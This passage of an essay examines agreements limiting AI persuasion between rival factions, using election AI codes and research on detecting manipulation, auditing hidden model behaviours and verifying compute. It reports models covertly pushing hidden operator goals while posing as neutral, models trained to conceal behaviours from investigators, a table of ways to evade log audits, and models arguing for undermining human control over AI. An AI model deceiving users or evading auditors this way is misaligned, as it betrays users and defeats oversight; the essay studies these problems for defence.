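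German parties wrote more precise rules two months before the February 2025 election. In the SPD's *Vereinbarung zu einem fairen Bundestagswahlkampf* (2024), six parties agreed to attach an inseparable label, "KI-generierter Inhalt" (AI-generated content), to all AI-generated images, video and audio. They also agreed not to attribute invented statements to rivals or target voters by religion or sexual identity. A party that noticed a breach would raise it with the other party's management. The Swiss Times' *Parties agree on fairness agreement for Bundestag elections* (2024) reports that the left-wing populist BSW refused to sign and that the far-right AfD was not involved. The signatories used the same document to rule out any cooperation with the AfD, which came second in the election.

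The closest precedent for the agreement the factions need is a code proposed in Quebec. *Proposition de code de bonne conduite pour l'utilisation de l'IA* (2025), by the Montreal-based AI organisations IVADO and CEIMIA, would bar parties from using AI to influence opinion through manipulation or by exploiting voters' vulnerability. People who receive targeted messages created by AI could find out in general terms why they got them. Parties would label AI messages that no human had reviewed and get consent to use personal data for targeting. No outside body would judge breaches, but the parties would take down offending content and set up a group to discuss how to apply the code.

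IVADO (2026) announced in August, six weeks before the provincial election, that four parties had endorsed the code. Two of the parties seem to have misunderstood or overstated it. The director of the governing Coalition avenir Québec said her party had committed to not using AI during the campaign, and the spokesperson for Québec solidaire said all the parties had agreed not to use AI for electoral purposes. The proposed code contains no such ban, and the Liberal leader talked about embracing AI's opportunities.

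The Conservative Party of Quebec was not among the four parties that endorsed the code. According to a March 2026 headline from *La Presse*, listed with Régis, Gagné and Dilhac's *Proposed Code of Conduct for the Use of AI* (2025), the Parti Québécois was ready to accept rules on AI if the Conservative leader, Éric Duhaime, agreed to them too. It eventually endorsed the code without him. Three days before the vote, Duhaime, who had not agreed to the code, told reporters that he had used AI to structure his latest book, according to The Canadian Press' *Conservative leader admits to using AI to write book* (2026).

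New Zealand's parties each set their own limits on using AI without a joint agreement, so none got anything in return. 1News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that they all opposed using AI to deceive voters, but some ruled out generative AI entirely while others planned to use it with labels or human control.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Agreement | Promise | Still allowed | Who judged breaches | Who stayed out | Result |
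|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant comity, from the 19th century | Keep to your own territory and leave others' converts alone | Preaching in your own territory | Missionary conferences | Non-Protestant missions | Lasted decades; gone by the mid-20th century |
| Balamand, 1993 | Catholics stop seeking Orthodox converts | Serving your own members; free individual choice | Joint church commissions | Six Orthodox churches absent | Principle restated in 2016; disputes continued |
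| Roosevelt and Litvinov, 1933 | No propaganda for violent change, including by groups under state control | Arguably, peaceful argument | Nobody named | The Communist International, according to Moscow | Formal US protest in 1935 |
| Broadcasting convention, 1936 | Stop broadcasts that incite disorder or war, or spread harmful falsehoods | Accurate broadcasts | Arbitration or an international court | Germany, Italy, Japan, Hungary | In force from 1938; did not stop hostile radio |
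| Swiss code, 2023 | Declare AI use; none in negative campaigns | Declared AI in positive campaigns | Nobody named | Radical-Liberals, People's Party | Covered a four-week campaign; no well-known breach |
| European Parliament code, 2024 | Label AI content; no deceptive fakes | Labelled AI content | Observers, without penalties | Most national parties | Identity and Democracy broke the labelling rule |
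| German agreement, 2024 | Fixed AI label; no invented statements by rivals | Labelled AI content; broad demographic targeting | The parties' managements | BSW, AfD | Covered a two-month campaign; no well-known breach of the AI rules |
| Quebec code, 2026 | No manipulation or exploitation of vulnerability by AI | Honest AI messages, some with labels | The parties themselves | Conservatives | Covered a six-week campaign; no well-known breach |

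The three entries without a well-known breach are weak evidence that such promises work. The campaigns were short, nobody was clearly responsible for checking for breaches, and the parties may not have given up much. Agence Science-Presse's *L'IA et les élections* (2026) concluded after the Quebec vote that nobody had yet linked misleading AI content to the result of any election. A party willing to give up a method of doubtful value might not give up one that could win it an election.

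### Clear promises and the price of breaking them

Promises were easiest to judge when they concerned things anyone could see, such as where a mission had built its church or whether a picture carried a label. Terms like "negative campaign" and "indirect control" were vague enough for each side to judge itself innocent. The Quebec parties' conflicting descriptions suggest that the factions should also agree on a short public summary of their pact, since most of their members will never read the full text.

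Making a promise clear doesn't ensure that people keep it. The European rule was simple enough for DFRLab to count the unlabelled images, but counting them didn't stop the alliance from using them. The problem has continued in France, where most parties never signed the European code. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections* (2024) identified 51 AI-generated images in French parties' campaigns that year, none of them labelled. The follow-up study, *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026), covered the two months before the March 2026 municipal elections. Most of the parties' AI-generated content still had no visible label, even where the files contained a hidden watermark identifying it as AI-made.

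The difference may be whether the other side can punish a breach. A mission that entered its neighbour's territory could expect the neighbour to enter its own. Catholics who went back to seeking converts risked another Orthodox walkout. But if one party drops its labels, its rivals don't hurt it by dropping theirs. They can only complain, and its voters may not care. Rassemblement National, the French member of Identity and Democracy, used AI-generated images in its 2024 campaign and won 31.5 percent of the French vote. The images didn't prevent this success, though they may not have contributed to it either.

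The factions would therefore do better to tie each promise to something the injured side can withhold, such as the payments and concessions in their pact. Complaints between managers, as in Germany, may settle honest mistakes. Danish parties' 2024 agreement on deepfakes similarly requires them to take disputes directly to each other first (Hofverberg 2024, *Denmark*). Neither arrangement would help much against a faction that cheats on purpose.

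### Outsiders and organisations at arm's length

In most of these cases, the parties and governments with the most to gain from a banned method refused to sign, or left others to use it. This is partly because a promise is easier to make if you never planned to break it. Franz Grüter, a member of parliament for the Swiss People's Party, pointed out to Swissinfo that private citizens and other political groups could keep attacking opponents whatever the parties agreed.

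He was right about the limits of such codes. During the 2024 European campaign, a single X account that had signed no code produced nine of the ten most shared posts under a hashtag accusing the French ruling party of wanting war, and it used AI-generated images to attack the party. In an article summarised in Tolerance.ca's *L'IA dans la campagne électorale au Québec* (2026), Catherine Régis, who helped write the code, and Amélie Côté said that AI use in the Quebec campaign came more from citizens than from politicians.

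Organisations linked to a signatory are a harder problem than unconnected ones. Litvinov's letter covered even groups under indirect control and groups that received Soviet money, but Moscow still denied responsibility for the International. The European code had a similar weakness. Identity and Democracy signed it, but member parties such as Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega were bound only if they signed too, and neither is on International IDEA's list. Matteo Salvini, Lega's leader, posted unlabelled AI-generated images throughout the last weeks of the campaign.

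The assistant that misled Omar belonged to an ally of the preservation faction, so the faction could make the same excuse. A better pact would name the companies, donors and campaign groups it covers, require each to sign, and hold the faction responsible for any that don't. New groups will appear, though, and a radical splinter group that thinks its leaders have sold out has a strong reason to keep persuading.

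A partial agreement can still be useful when some factions refuse to sign. The Parti Québécois signed without its Conservative rival, presumably because it thought that it was giving up little or that voters would approve. But if the banned method works, each signatory loses supporters to the factions that didn't sign. The agreement could let signatories answer an outsider's campaign by honest means while keeping their promises to each other.

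### The people on the receiving end

Under comity, the people being shielded had almost no say. Missionaries drew the boundaries, and a convert who preferred the church in the next district had no vote on them. Church representatives also wrote the Balamand statement, but it required bishops to respect believers' religious liberty, consult them, and let them organise to express their opinions. Believers were to decide "without pressure from outside" which church to belong to. Jonas, the doubting preservationist, would have a much better claim to hear the growth faction's case under Balamand's rules than under comity.

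Voters didn't approve the party codes either, but they had less reason to object. Labels give voters information without withholding any arguments, and few people want to hear fabricated statements attributed to politicians. In the agreements between states, the Constitution protected American citizens by limiting what Roosevelt could promise, so he couldn't offer to silence them in exchange for Soviet restraint. The factions could adopt a similar limit by stating in their pact that neither leadership may punish members for seeking out the other side.

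### What changes with AI persuasion

A missionary can talk to only one village at a time, and a mission that trespasses on another's territory needs staff and buildings that its neighbours can see. Radio reached millions, but a foreign government could listen to the same broadcast as everyone else. An AI advocate can reach as many people as radio while speaking to each of them privately, so a faction that wanted to enforce a rule like comity's would first have to find a way to check conversations it can't overhear.

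The party codes also mostly govern pictures and recordings, even though the largest persuasive effects in experiments come from conversation. Politicians already use chatbots in their campaigns, as Lin notes in *Combler le vide réglementaire*. The proposed Quebec code's only rule specifically about party chatbots is that they should direct people to official election information. Its general ban on manipulation would cover a dishonest chatbot, but an honest one could still argue for its party at any length with every voter in the province.

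The old agreements also rested on the assumption that the persuader goes to the listener. According to an estimate cited by Agence Science-Presse, one Quebecer in five used AI during the 2026 campaign to compare parties and candidates. They mostly used general-purpose assistants, whose makers had not signed the code. If preservationists form their views on growth by asking an assistant, a pact between the two factions will protect them only if the company behind that assistant is part of it.

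## Whether compliance can be checked

Each faction would need a way to check whether the other is keeping the agreement. It can't monitor the other's AI, but its own members receive that AI's messages. The simplest plan is therefore to have an AI system read these messages and flag anything manipulative, since people rarely notice that an AI is steering them.

### Recognising a manipulative message

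In 2021, Christiano described a future in which automated systems looked at most of his messages before he did and told him what effect the sender intended. Dai imagined telling his own AI to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believed some ideology and began spreading it, and to avoid setting off the filters. He asked how a filter would tell that apart from a normal conversation about right and wrong.

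Christiano thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one. The clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one he predicts will best manipulate the target. A defender with equally good AI can make the same prediction about that message.

Dai replied that the attack he had in mind would look like ordinary human talk about ethics, but an AI would have optimised it to lead to a chosen conclusion. It might well contain a philosophical error that neither the target nor the target's AI could detect, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy. This objection is serious because two equally capable AI systems could both predict that a message will move Ingrid towards growth without either determining whether it should.

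Christiano answered with a simple model. Suppose Ingrid's assistant looks after her savings and has to decide whether to give them to the growth faction. *X* is the judgment she would reach through idealised deliberation. Nobody can run that process, so the assistant observes *X*′, the judgment she actually reaches, and forms *X*″, its best estimate of *X*. The growth faction sends her a message *M* to distort *X*′, hoping to shift *X*″ as well. Christiano claims that if the assistant knows everything the growth faction knows, *M* can't push *X*″ in any direction the faction could predict, because the assistant can see that *M* will sway Ingrid and gives her judgment less weight.

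For example, suppose the assistant starts out thinking that *X* is equally likely to be yes or no, and that Ingrid's actual judgment matches *X* 80 percent of the time. If she says yes, *X*″ is an 80 percent chance of yes, and if she says no, it is 20 percent. Now the growth faction sends a message that turns half of her noes into yeses, whatever *X* is. In 100 such cases she says yes 75 times instead of 50, but *X* is yes in only 45 of those 75. Her yes now justifies an estimate of only 60 percent, while her no still justifies 20. The average estimate is

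0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50 percent,

exactly what it was without the message.

This protects Ingrid less than it seems to. If the assistant donates whenever its estimate is above 50 percent, the message has raised the chance of a donation from 50 to 75 percent, much as the survey of the moon won her vote without changing her average estimate. The assistant could prevent this by blocking the message. But the model covers only what the assistant does for her, and when Ingrid votes, she follows *X*′, which the message has changed.

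Christiano himself listed other gaps. Nobody has defined the ideal process, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't, which matters because those people's views are also evidence about *X*.

### Slant that shows only in bulk

To make Dai's attack more concrete, Christiano supposed that the persuader thinks of a few things a human might plausibly say and sends whichever best serves its purpose. Each message looks natural, but the effects of the choices add up.

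Suppose half of all natural messages on the subject favour growth and half favour preservation. The persuader drafts two and sends the one more favourable to growth. It sends a message favouring preservation only when both drafts favour preservation, which happens a quarter of the time, so 75 percent of its messages favour growth. Ingrid's assistant can't learn much from one message, but it can count how many favour growth. Out of 23 messages, an even-handed correspondent would send 11 or 12 that do, and the persuader about 17. If the assistant flags any correspondent who sends 16 or more, it will wrongly flag an even-handed one less than 5 percent of the time and catch the persuader 80 percent of the time.

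A persuader that intervenes less often is harder to catch. If it chooses between two drafts for only one message in five, 55 percent of its messages favour growth, and the same test needs about 620 messages. When Velez and colleagues tested a covert assistant, relevant messages came up in about 3.4 percent of conversations. At that rate, Ingrid would need about 18,000 conversations to collect enough, so her faction would have to pool the records of many members.

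More seriously, a sincere believer may produce the same 75 percent. A growth supporter who writes every word herself will mostly make points in favour of growth. The assumption that natural messages split evenly is also disputable, since honest discussion would favour growth more often if the arguments for it were better. Christiano conceded much of this. A defender can tell which of two messages does more for growth, but it can't see the drafts the persuader threw away, so it can't distinguish a surprising slant from a discussion that naturally favours one side. Sixteen messages out of 23 are therefore evidence of slant, but they don't show that anyone broke the pact.

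In an experiment on everyday decisions, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between what a reader can and can't detect. The paper takes the position of an auditor who sees a conversation but not the instructions behind it. The researchers recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended without a hidden goal, then secretly told it to promote the other. All but one of the models did so. One airline assistant, for example, had consistently advised a customer short of money to take a $420 refund. With a hidden goal, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take a $150 voucher.

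The researchers trained detectors that could identify with up to 83 percent accuracy whether a push exploited something the customer had revealed, such as anxiety or lack of money. The detectors were much worse at identifying whether the push came from a hidden goal, because models sometimes push an option without being told to. When the assistant was told to hide its goal and sound balanced, the detectors scored between 53 and 61 on a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. When it was told to give only plain facts, they scored 48. Two people who tried a sample of the hidden cases got 56 and 66 percent right. Training the detectors on examples of hidden goals raised their score to 84 on models that weren't in the training data, but they did worse on styles of hiding that were missing from it.

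These were single replies to invented customers, and a detector would have more evidence in a long conversation. Even so, the results suggest that Ingrid's assistant could help enforce a rule against exploiting weaknesses, while an advocate that uses only well-chosen facts could pass for a neutral adviser.

False alarms are another difficulty if manipulation is rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had AI judges look for ten kinds of hidden intention, including political manipulation. When GPT-4.1 knew which kind to look for, it caught 88 percent of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the innocent ones. Suppose 1,000 conversations in 100,000 are manipulative. At those rates the judge would flag 880 of them and 9,900 innocent ones, so about eleven alarms in twelve would be false. Judges did worse when they didn't know what kind of manipulation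 to expect, and one of them, o3, missed 52 percent. The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 in that test but missed more manipulation. Later models may well do better, but they will still lack a settled standard for what a reply free of manipulation looks like, a problem the researchers point out.

### Inspecting the sender's system

Drafts that the persuader discards never leave its computers, so a faction that wants proof of a breach has to look there. It could ask to see the AI's instructions, its training records, and the logs of what it told people.

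Instructions are the easiest thing to check. A one-sentence instruction was enough to make most of Jiang's assistants push a hidden goal, and the researchers suggest that platforms could require businesses to register such goals so that an auditor could look them up. The factions could likewise publish every instruction they give to an AI advocate. A faction that wanted to cheat would then train the bias into the model and keep it out of the instructions.

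*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI investigator could uncover that kind of training in 56 models built for the purpose. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and was trained not to confess it. By talking to the models, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts, with ten guesses allowed per attempt. The best additional tool, which used a second AI to produce many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and a faction could choose whichever training method was harder to detect.

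More encouragingly for the factions, the investigator, a fairly small model (Claude Haiku 4.5), found a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts just by talking to the models. A strong moral lean may therefore be hard to conceal.

Training records would be better evidence than guesses from behaviour. They could show, for instance, that the company behind Ingrid's assistant rewarded it whenever users donated to growth causes. But few outsiders see such records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, and that the companies strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. It proposes audits by independent third parties with secure access to a company's internal information. Even these auditors might find nothing wrong in the records if the assistant had become biased by accident,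 for example because growth supporters rate answers more often than preservationists do.

Logs suit most of the rules in the pact outlined earlier, though each rule has its own loophole:

| Rule | Evidence of a breach | How a faction might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Speak only to members who ask | A conversation with no request | Run the campaign on a system that keeps no logs |
| Disclose employer and goal | A missing statement at the start | Disclose in words that people skip |
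| Keep to a human pace | Word counts and reply times | Have several AI systems talk to the same person |
| Tell no lies | Fact-checks of sampled replies | Mislead with true statements |
| Give the best opposing points on request | Weak answers to an auditor's questions | Recognise the auditor and answer better than usual |
| Keep general assistants neutral | Slant across thousands of users | Lean only when talking to people who are wavering |

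A faction could also falsify its logs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one defence. Devices attached to the network record what the hardware ran, and the operator commits to those records before knowing which ones an inspector will pick. The inspector then has a random sample of the work rerun to check that it matches the records. This could confirm that only approved models ran, and only for permitted uses.

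Inspectors can't check computers they don't know exist. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore separate checking declared uses of AI from making sure there are no undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent methods that governments could combine: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. They think these could eventually give governments confidence about projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, although much of the technology doesn't exist yet. They also warn that a cheat will exploit whichever of these two tasks the inspectors do worse.

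A persuasion campaign could be far too small for these methods. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI sent six or seven replies per conversation, about 1,900 words in total. If one chip can generate 1,000 words a second by serving many people at once, it could hold a conversation of that length with each of a million preservationists in about 22 days. Even at a hundredth of that speed, 22 chips could do it in 100 days. Baker's team think that chip features and network taps might still work at this scale if a leading model is kept encrypted so that it runs only on monitored chips, but this would not help with a model that anyone can download.

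### Inspectors that keep secrets

Inspection also reveals information unrelated to compliance. If the preservation faction's leaders read logs of the growth faction's conversations, they would learn which arguments work on their members. They would also learn that Jonas has been asking about growth, which he may have good reason to keep private.

Arms control has long had the difficulty that inspections to check compliance are also opportunities for spying. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish a test from an earthquake. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspecting.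 Daley expects a vicious circle with AI, in which fear of spying leads each side to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubts, and opponents of the deal use the doubts to demand more access.

Rivals usually inspect each other directly. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification arrangements in two-party arms control agreements, and the parties did the checking themselves in 58 of them. Direct inspection works for missile silos but is a poor model for checking private conversations.

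The factions could instead jointly hire an AI auditor, as Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes for rivals in general. They would first agree on its questions, such as "Did this AI approach any preservationist who hadn't asked to hear from it?" The auditor would read all of the growth faction's data and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then send both sides its answers and its opinion of how complete its access had been, and delete the data. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) had earlier argued that a capable model could act as a trusted third party, for instance by telling two millionaires which of them is richer without revealing either fortune.

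A working prototype exists for part of the checking process. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran a language model inside a sealed area of a computer that the owner can't read or alter. The hardware signs a statement identifying the code that ran, so both factions could confirm that nobody had replaced the auditor with one that favored one side. The sealed model could still reveal private data in its answers, so Duddu and He trained it to resist leading questions and added a monitor that rewrites answers containing secrets. The factions would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the design doesn't defend against spies who work out secrets from physical traces of the computation.

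Mathematical proof might one day replace some of this trust. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies how to check an AI's output without learning the private data behind it. But it notes limits on how quickly anyone can verify work that draws on outside resources, even when privacy doesn't matter.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is optimistic that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley is more doubtful, because the answers to several narrow questions can together reveal a secret. If the preservation faction could ask the auditor a new question every week, it could ask whether anyone in one town had consulted the growth faction's AI, then whether anyone on one street had, and soon it would find Jonas. The factions should therefore agree on all the questions in advance and allow answers only about the faction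 as a whole.

The questions should also have clear answers. An auditor that reports only yes or no is very useful for a rule about unrequested conversations, but for a rule against manipulation it would hide the evidence needed to tell a real breach from a false alarm. Forethought itself thinks the most valuable versions of this technology need reliability that may be hard to reach, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. Governments may pay for some of the development. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

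### AI companies as enforcers

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they decide what those models will argue for. If these companies blocked the use of their models for banned persuasion, the factions would have much less to inspect.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measured how often models tried to persuade a simulated person when told to, whether or not the attempt would have worked. The leading models in the study tried almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. Many models that would refuse to help a user commit a crime tried to persuade someone else to commit it.

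The team repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for extreme harms such as mass murder, but they refused only 15 to 20 percent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control over AI. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly everything, although its predecessor had argued for the extreme harms only 35 percent of the time. When the researchers let Gemini 3 Pro reason for longer, the rate at which it argued for those harms fell from about 90 percent to about 25 percent.

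Models with these rules would campaign for either faction, because settling galaxies and leaving planets alone are both respectable causes. But the improvement in GPT and Claude shows that a company can almost eliminate a kind of persuasion if it wants to, and the same may be true of hidden persuasion. In Jiang's experiment, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the operator's secret goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies, whatever its instructions, while the Gemini models pushed it in 86.5 to 91.4 percent when told simply to pursue it. A company could therefore enforce rules about how its model persuades without restricting the subject. Its model would argue for growth whenever Ingrid asked, but would refuse to do so while posing as neutral.

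The results also show why the factions shouldn't rely on a company's assurances. Rates for Gemini rose and fell between releases with no clear trend, so somebody would have to test every new version. No company can enforce rules on a model that people have already downloaded. In a five-week student project in 2026, Begmuratov gave four downloadable models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models tried to persuade users of the statements 85 to 100 percent of the time.

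Relying on AI companies would also give them much of the power that the pact is supposed to keep from the factions. A handful of managers would decide which moral arguments AI could present to most of the public. If they sympathised with the growth faction, they could judge the preservation faction's advocate manipulative and approve its rival, or let their own general-purpose assistant favour growth. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The factions could require a neutral panel's agreement before a company suspends an advocate.

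Anyone could also test a company's model for bias by swapping the sides in a request. Without revealing their affiliation, the tester would ask the model to convert a preservationist, then make the same request about a growth supporter. If the model refused the first request 95 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, the company would need to explain the difference. Equal refusal rates wouldn't prove that the model was neutral, because it might still argue better for one side.

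### Making cheating unprofitable

Catching a cheat achieves little if cheating still pays. A faction that cares only about results will keep the pact if

*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is what the faction gains by cheating. If a secret campaign would win influence worth 10 and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty has to be more than 50.

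This assumes that the cheat keeps its gain after being caught. If it had to give the gain back, it would profit only when it escaped detection, and the condition would be

*pF* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

The penalty would then only have to exceed 40. With an 80 percent chance of detection, the difference is proportionally much greater, because the penalty must exceed only 2.5 if the gain is returned, but 12.5 if it isn't.

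A faction can't return converts like Omar without manipulating them again, so the stricter condition applies, and sometimes no penalty is large enough to meet it. In the contest model with equally good AI, a faction that successfully cheats on an even truce gains almost 50 percent of the total influence. If the chance of detection is much below one half, the penalty would have to be larger than everything at stake.

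The factions could avoid part of this problem by transferring influence and leaving people's beliefs alone. If the preservation faction's secret campaign had won it an extra 3 percent of the influence, it would give up 3 percent of its share of the galaxies, plus a penalty, and Omar could believe whatever he liked. But the factions would have to estimate how much the campaign had achieved, and the preservation faction might refuse to give anything up once it had become the stronger side. Each faction should therefore hand over something valuable to a neutral body at the start, like the money in escrow that Ord suggested for moral trades.

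The timing of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. Similarly, a growth faction that had already sent probes to other galaxies might not care what it had to forfeit on Earth. The pact could put any irreversible decision on hold until an auditor with full access has checked for violations.

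Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If the preservation faction ran a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every month, an honest and even-handed growth faction would have a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. A suspicious message count should therefore lead to an audit, and any penalty should depend on what the auditor finds. Daley recommends a similar series of steps for agreements between states, starting with closer inspection.

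### Splinter groups and proxies

Suppose ten growth supporters decide that their leaders have betrayed trillions of future people by signing the pact. They download a model, rent a few chips and start converting preservationists. No AI company can stop them, and the operation uses too little power for meters to detect. A whistleblower is also unlikely, because the group is small and devoted, and Baker's team observe that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are.

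To outsiders, this group looks just like a proxy that the growth faction's leaders set up to cheat for them. Proxies make deterrence harder because an inspector has to find the campaign and then trace it to the leaders. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance of catching the leaders falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the penalty needed to deter them rises from two to four times what they gain by cheating.

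The pact could make each faction pay for anything that anyone does in its name. That would give leaders a strong reason to control their extremists, but it would also punish them for people they can't control. It would also tempt the preservation faction to set up a fake growth group, have it break the rules clumsily and collect the penalty. A fairer rule would hold a faction fully responsible for groups that it funds or supplies with AI systems or information about the other side's members. The faction would have to publicly disown real splinter groups, cut off any help to them and tell its rival what it knows about them, and it would pay for their actions only if it failed to do so.

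The pact should allow an ordinary growth supporter to ask her own assistant for help writing to Ingrid, because the factions could police that only by reading everybody's private letters. But if the growth faction gave a million supporters an app that chose which preservationists to contact and drafted every message, the pact should treat that as an AI campaign, even though people signed the messages. It would be among the easier breaches to prove, because a million people would have a copy of the app.

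## Restraint on persuasion during a long reflection

The growth and preservation factions may get only one chance to decide whether people should settle other galaxies. Supporters of a long reflection think humanity should first spend a long time working out what it values. During that time, a pact on persuasion would affect which arguments people hear, whom they hear them from and how much they trust each other.

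### Where the idea comes from

Toby Ord gave the long reflection a central place in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In his plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of destroying its own future is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, and only after that set out to achieve its potential. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, suggested a length of "perhaps tens of thousands of years" (quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection*, 2020). Its example of a decision worth delaying was whether to spread to the stars.

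In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described the long reflection as a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would be. He thought this would be worth spending many centuries on. More recently, he has treated it as one version of a broader goal he calls viatopia, a society that is on track for a near-best future even if it doesn't yet know what that future is. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* says such a society should organise its debates so that better arguments win over time.

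Waiting would lose surprisingly little of the future's value. Ord notes that entire galaxies move beyond our reach every year, but that the loss is slow in relative terms. Christiano roughly estimated that each year of delay reduces the future's value by about a billionth. At that rate, a reflection of 10,000 years would reduce it by 0.001 percent. Even the growth faction, which counts every delayed life as a loss, could accept this if the reflection made a good outcome slightly more likely.

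### Hanson's criticism

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the drawbacks would be much greater, because a long reflection would need so much control over everyone. His article *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021) is the best-known attack on the proposal. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the article, quotes passages in which he points out that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that nobody could reverse without enormous expense. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only guarded against nuclear war, asteroids and pandemics. People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it, and the regime might last forever.

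Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, also doubts that a society could keep this up for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment. He suggests that moral philosophy might not do well without real circumstances to work on.

One participant in the forum discussion replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as it kept searching for the truth and ruled out changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and coordination you allow, so it isn't clear that anything except total extinction is irreversible. Ord seems to want something looser than the version Hanson criticizes. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, he has said he never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, though he still thinks humanity should aim for something close to it.

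Hanson's criticism is convincing against a halt to nearly all change, but weaker against postponing a few decisions, such as launching probes to other galaxies, while ordinary life continues. But part of it also applies to the persuasion pact. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book, Hanson argues that any central power strong enough to protect deliberation and limit competition could end up fixing values permanently. A body that had policed moral persuasion for centuries might be well placed to do that.

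### Learning and becoming

The length of the pact would depend on how much AI can speed up the reflection. Torges distinguishes two things people call reflection, learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate factual beliefs, and superintelligent AI could do a lot of this very fast. People could accept the AI's findings at once, as most of us already accept what experts say, or take longer to understand them. Becoming means changing what you value and how you make decisions, which Torges thinks happens at the pace of a human life.

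Suppose an AI simulates Ingrid, the preservationist, millions of times and reports that after enough thought she would care only about making as much of a particular crystal as possible. She doesn't care about the crystal now, and the report doesn't make her care. Her simulated self came to value it through experiences Ingrid hasn't had and choices she hasn't made. Other ways of simulating her might give different answers, and she would have to choose which to trust. She could hand the decision to an AI, but she would then have to choose whether it should serve her present values or the values she might develop. Torges thinks much the same holds even if there are moral facts, because she could learn them and still not want to act on them.

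Predicting her choice wouldn't save time either. Suppose an AI tells Ingrid, "You will end up supporting growth," and she does. Either she would have supported growth anyway, or the prediction helped to bring it about. Torges uses this to show that predictions can't replace her own reflection, but they could also be used to manipulate her. An AI working for the growth faction could tell every preservationist that wiser versions of themselves favour growth, and few of them could check the claim.

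Lyu and colleagues used chatbots to produce lasting shifts in moral judgment, so Torges may underestimate how quickly values can change. But it probably takes years of living with a new value for someone to find out whether she still endorses it. If people are to make the final decisions themselves, the pact would have to last much longer than the few weeks or months that some thinkers now expect a reflection to take.

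### How persuasion could decide the outcome

A long reflection is meant to find the views that best survive scrutiny, but it could end with the views of whichever faction persuaded best. Ord warns in *The Precipice* that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and last, though it matters more when people encourage rigorous debate. Moorhouse and MacAskill add in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that the catchiest ideas might also make people less willing to change their minds later.

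More time for reflection may help such ideas. Suppose that each year an idea wins over 10 percent of the people who don't hold it and loses 10 percent of those who do. It will settle at half the population. Now suppose another idea wins over only 1 percent of the remaining people each year, but nobody ever gives it up. It will have 63 percent of the population after 100 years and practically everyone after 1,000. So in a long reflection, how hard an idea is to leave matters a great deal, even if the idea spreads slowly. The factions should therefore worry about AI that converts people and also about AI that stops them from changing their minds, including when leaders use it on their own members.

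Technology could also let people make their beliefs permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) predicts that people will probably be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could make himself unshakeably certain, and a political extremist could do the same to prove his loyalty. If the growth faction's AI converted Ingrid, she could make the conversion permanent the next day.

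### Four rules for the reflection

The factions could deliberate apart, talk to each other without AI persuasion, let AI filters screen what passes between them, or compete openly. The likely effects are as follows:

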